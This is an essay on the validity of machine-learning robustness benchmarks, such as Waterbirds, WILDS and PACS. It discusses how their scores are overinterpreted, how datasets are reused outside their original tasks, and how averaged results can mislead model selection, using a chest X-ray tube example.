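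In *Bridge*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in an image. They aim to reduce spurious correlations by blocking the effects of confounders such as lighting, style and objects that often appear together. They report better results than earlier methods on artistic images and on pictures taken with new cameras, in bad weather or from drones.

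These results are good evidence that the method helps under those shifts, but much weaker evidence that it works by removing spurious correlations, since a detector that was better at recognizing objects would also score higher. To test the explanation, the researchers could change one confounder, such as the lighting, while keeping the objects the same, and check whether the new method loses less accuracy than the old one.

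*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) includes an experiment on whether object detection models rely on colour. Buses and trucks are mostly white in its data, so a model can learn to associate them with that colour. The researchers cropped the images to reduce other influences, trained models on four biased datasets, and tested them on both biased and unbiased images. They found that the models may depend too much on colour. Running the same test on a model trained with a new method would show whether the method reduces that dependence.

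*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes the opposite leap, from constructed tests to practical use. It reports high worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, and concludes that its method offers "a stronger foundation for real-world applications". Its tests are harder than usual. On Waterbirds, for instance, the researchers also changed the mix of species within the smallest group, and most competing methods lost accuracy. The scores therefore support a claim about broken correlations combined with changes inside a small group. They don't show how often such changes occur in practice, or how the method performs on images from a new source. The researchers also warn that the standard test sets may give too optimistic a picture.

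The term "real-world" is ambiguous because it can describe either the data or the shift. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes its six datasets, which include CelebA and Waterbirds, as "both real-world and synthetic". CelebA contains real portraits, but its test portraits come from the same collection as its training portraits. The difficulty comes from scoring small groups, such as blond men, separately.

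Other papers make claims closer to what the benchmark can show. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds, even when every training image had a matching background. Reweighting the training images could not achieve this, because there were no exceptions to reweight. The new method also beat a control given the same amount of extra data. The paper concludes that the model has become robust to backgrounds, which is what Waterbirds tests. It also claims that this holds however strongly bird type and background are correlated, which goes slightly too far, since the Waterbirds experiments covered only correlations of 95% and 100%.

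Using a WILDS dataset to test for spurious correlations can be appropriate. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does this with the WILDS version of CivilComments. The test fits the dataset's design, which scores models on the group of comments on which they perform worst. Users therefore need to check the purpose of each dataset as well as that of the collection.

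A dataset's purpose can also change when other researchers adapt it. Zhang and colleagues built NICO++ to test recognition in new settings, which does not require any setting to mislead the model. SubpopBench scores its version of NICO++ on the worst group, and Bell and colleagues later treated it as a valid benchmark for spurious correlations. Curators can also misread each other's work. Zhang and colleagues list WILDS among datasets that apply synthetic transformations to existing images, but Koh and colleagues made it specifically to provide natural shifts.

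### How often datasets leave their original task

These examples do not show how often researchers use datasets outside their original purpose. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured a related practice, the use of datasets created for a different task. They analysed 33,034 uses of 960 datasets in Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to datasets and tasks. The table shows the median over tasks in each field.

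| Field | Share of dataset uses that borrow from another task | Share of datasets in use that researchers created for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology, such as domain adaptation | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Natural language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most tasks have many datasets of their own, but outside natural language processing, researchers more often use datasets made for other tasks. In image generation, researchers tested on datasets made for that task in only 7.49% of papers. Use is also concentrated on a few datasets, and datasets from twelve institutions account for more than half of all uses in the catalogue.

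Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing datasets is not necessarily a problem and has been central to progress in methods. Robustness research depends on it. Waterbirds reuses two existing image collections, and Camelyon17-wilds reuses slides from a pathology competition. The curators of both adapted the data to their new purpose and documented the result.

The study also cannot detect the kind of overreach discussed above. Hong and colleagues tested a detection method on detection datasets, so a catalogue of tasks would show nothing unusual, even though their explanation of the score goes further than the score supports. The 74.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often researchers claim too much, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

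### Can a benchmark measure robustness in general?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as visual or language understanding.

Their argument has three parts. The tasks in supposedly general benchmarks are often chosen for convenience. For example, the makers of GLUE, a collection of English language tests, started from about 30 proposals by colleagues and filtered them partly by licensing and data format. The data also come from particular places. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States. Finally, researchers and companies treat success on these limited tasks as progress towards the general ability, and companies cite it in their marketing.

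The argument applies equally to "robustness". A model can ignore backgrounds and still fail at a new hospital, so a single robustness score would hide the difference. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context. For broader questions, they suggest methods such as audits, separate results for each group, and counterfactual tests, which change one thing about an input and check whether the answer changes. Swapping the background behind an animal is one such test.

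Model rankings on a benchmark can hold on new data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* points out that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, while the ranking of models hardly changed. A model chosen for its high score on the original test set would therefore still have been a good choice. Because the new test sets imitate the old ones, this result supports using the benchmark to rank models for similar photographs, but not for every possible shift.

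*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for claims based on a score. Content validity means that a test covers everything it is supposed to measure. Criterion validity means that its scores match an outside result, possibly a future one. A forecast needs evidence of criterion validity. For Camelyon17-wilds, that would mean checking whether models that do well at its test hospital also do well at other new hospitals.

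An audit can be useful even if it covers little and doesn't predict average accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark's scores may still respond to a meaningful intervention even when the benchmark is unsuitable as a label for a broad ability. Waterbirds is useful in this way if its scores fall when a model relies more on backgrounds.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that good evidence that a model has an ability is not enough to show that it will do well in practice. Suppose a Waterbirds score shows that a model ignores backgrounds. The model may still do poorly at a new camera trap, because unfamiliar backgrounds explain only some of the errors there, as Beery and colleagues' cropped pictures showed. The developer therefore also needs to test the model on pictures from new cameras.

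### Two errors and their costs

Developers who treat a natural-shift score as an audit can wrongly conclude that a model has no hidden dependence. They can also reject a model that would do well in practice because they read an audit result as a forecast.

The model described earlier relies on chest tubes and finds 95% of collapsed lungs with a tube but only 50% of those without. Suppose a second model looks only at the lungs, finds 75% of both groups and raises as many false alarms as the first, and that 80% of the cases in two hospitals' archives have a tube.

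| Share of collapsed lungs found | First hospital's archive | Second hospital's archive | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses tubes | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| Model that ignores tubes | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who trains at the first hospital and tests at the second will see no drop in performance for the model that uses tubes. If the developer concludes that this model has learned to recognize collapsed lungs and uses it on untreated patients, the model will miss 250 more cases per thousand than the other model would.

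Now suppose researchers want to find past cases in these archives for a medical study. An audit on untreated patients would reveal the first model's reliance on tubes. But if the researchers rejected the model for that reason, they would miss 110 more cases per thousand. Tubes are a useful cue for this purpose as long as they remain equally common in the archives.

False reassurance is worse in this example, partly because more cases go undetected. An untreated patient may also be seriously harmed, while the study only has fewer cases. The developer gets no warning, because the test at the second hospital looks like a success, whereas the researchers could discover their mistake by comparing both models on a labelled sample from the archives.

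Rejecting a good model can be just as serious in other settings. If the only alternative to an imperfect tumour detector is a less accurate one, rejecting the imperfect detector harms patients. Users therefore need to compare the likely consequences of both errors, and can't assume that the model with the higher worst-case score is always the cautious choice.

### Who is at fault when a test is "misspecified"?

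The abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the success of ERM to misspecified datasets that lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations, "the setting they are meant to evaluate".

None of the WILDS curators' criteria for choosing datasets required that a spurious correlation break. A dataset such as FMoW-wilds can therefore do what its curators intended and still be unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious correlations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise describe the goal of domain generalization broadly, as predicting well on distributions that differ from the training data.

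The charge is fairer if "meant" refers to what researchers who use the datasets intend. Many of them motivate a new method with an example like cows on grass, then evaluate it on datasets where using a cue like the grass may help. Salaudeen and colleagues were more careful in their earlier workshop paper, where they asked which datasets are reliable proxies for one purpose, causal representation learning, which tries to base predictions on features with a causal link to the label. A dataset can fail as a proxy for that purpose without being flawed as a test of something else.

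Curators still bear some responsibility. Koh and colleagues hoped that developers would use the domain labels in WILDS to train models invariant to domain-specific features, and they included IRM among their baselines. A reader could easily take a higher WILDS score as evidence that a method had achieved this invariance. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such confusion arises when documentation doesn't state explicitly what a benchmark measures and offers little evidence for the intended interpretation.

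Poor documentation is common elsewhere in AI. According to EvalSafetyGap, a review by Bean and others screened 46,114 articles and examined 445 that introduced or studied benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of these benchmarks had no definition of what they measured or a contested one, and that nearly half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. The review covered language-model benchmarks, so these figures may not apply to datasets for distribution shift. By comparison, the WILDS curators explained their choices in unusual detail.

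Whoever makes the broader claim bears most of the responsibility. The curators of WILDS cannot foresee every explanation that someone will offer for a higher score, but the person offering one can run another test. The phrase "misspecified for evaluating robustness to spurious correlations", which also appears in the disputed abstract, fairly describes many datasets, but shortening it to "misspecified" is unfair because that leaves out the purpose.

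Better reporting would make such misunderstandings less likely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on a review of 52 studies and finds agreement that reporting is a weak point in AI evaluation. It proposes adding an interpretive layer to published results. For a shift benchmark, that layer could include the test domains, any correlation known to change, and the conclusions the curators consider justified.

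### Choosing benchmarks, averages and models

Stanford HAI lists three recommendations by Salaudeen and colleagues. Researchers should prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, be careful with averages over datasets, and avoid selecting models using evaluations that don't reflect the intended use. As explained earlier, the first suits audits but not forecasts, while the other two apply to both.

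Even an average over the domains of a single dataset can hide a loss on one of them. The table shows PACS results from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). DynMoE, one of the methods it compares, splits the work among several specialized parts of a network.

| Test domain | ERM | DynMoE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 86.2% | 89.0% | +2.8 |
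| Cartoons | 76.0% | 81.2% | +5.2 |
| Photographs | 95.9% | 98.9% | +3.0 |
| Sketches | 77.1% | 71.7% | −5.4 |
| Average | 83.8% | 85.2% | +1.4 |

A developer who needs to recognize sketches should choose ERM over DynMoE, even though ERM has the lower average. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search documents, similarly recommends that users find out from its results which domains a model has not learned, and then choose a model that does well on data like their own. The model in tenth place overall came first on one of the benchmark's multilingual parts, and the model in 28th place came first on a Japanese part.

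Averages also give a percentage point of accuracy the same value on every task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

Choosing among trained models is harder. In-distribution validation data can favour a model that relies on a misleading cue, as on Colored MNIST. Selecting with test data uses information that developers would not have in practice. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns against this leakage from test data and recommends evaluating each model on several test domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless its developers specify how to select a model.

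Separate validation data with labels for the misleading feature can help with model selection, but the quality of those labels matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined model selection on several datasets, including Follicles. With correct labels, the model with the best validation score also did best on the test data, although models with similar validation scores could still differ noticeably there. With labels from SpRAy, an automatic tool for finding such features, validation scores no longer tracked test performance, and selection was about as good as picking a model at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one in the test data.

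A developer who wants to detect collapsed lungs in untreated patients should therefore use X-rays taken before treatment to select a model, and have someone check that no tube is visible. X-rays from another hospital would be a poor substitute if most of its patients already had tubes.
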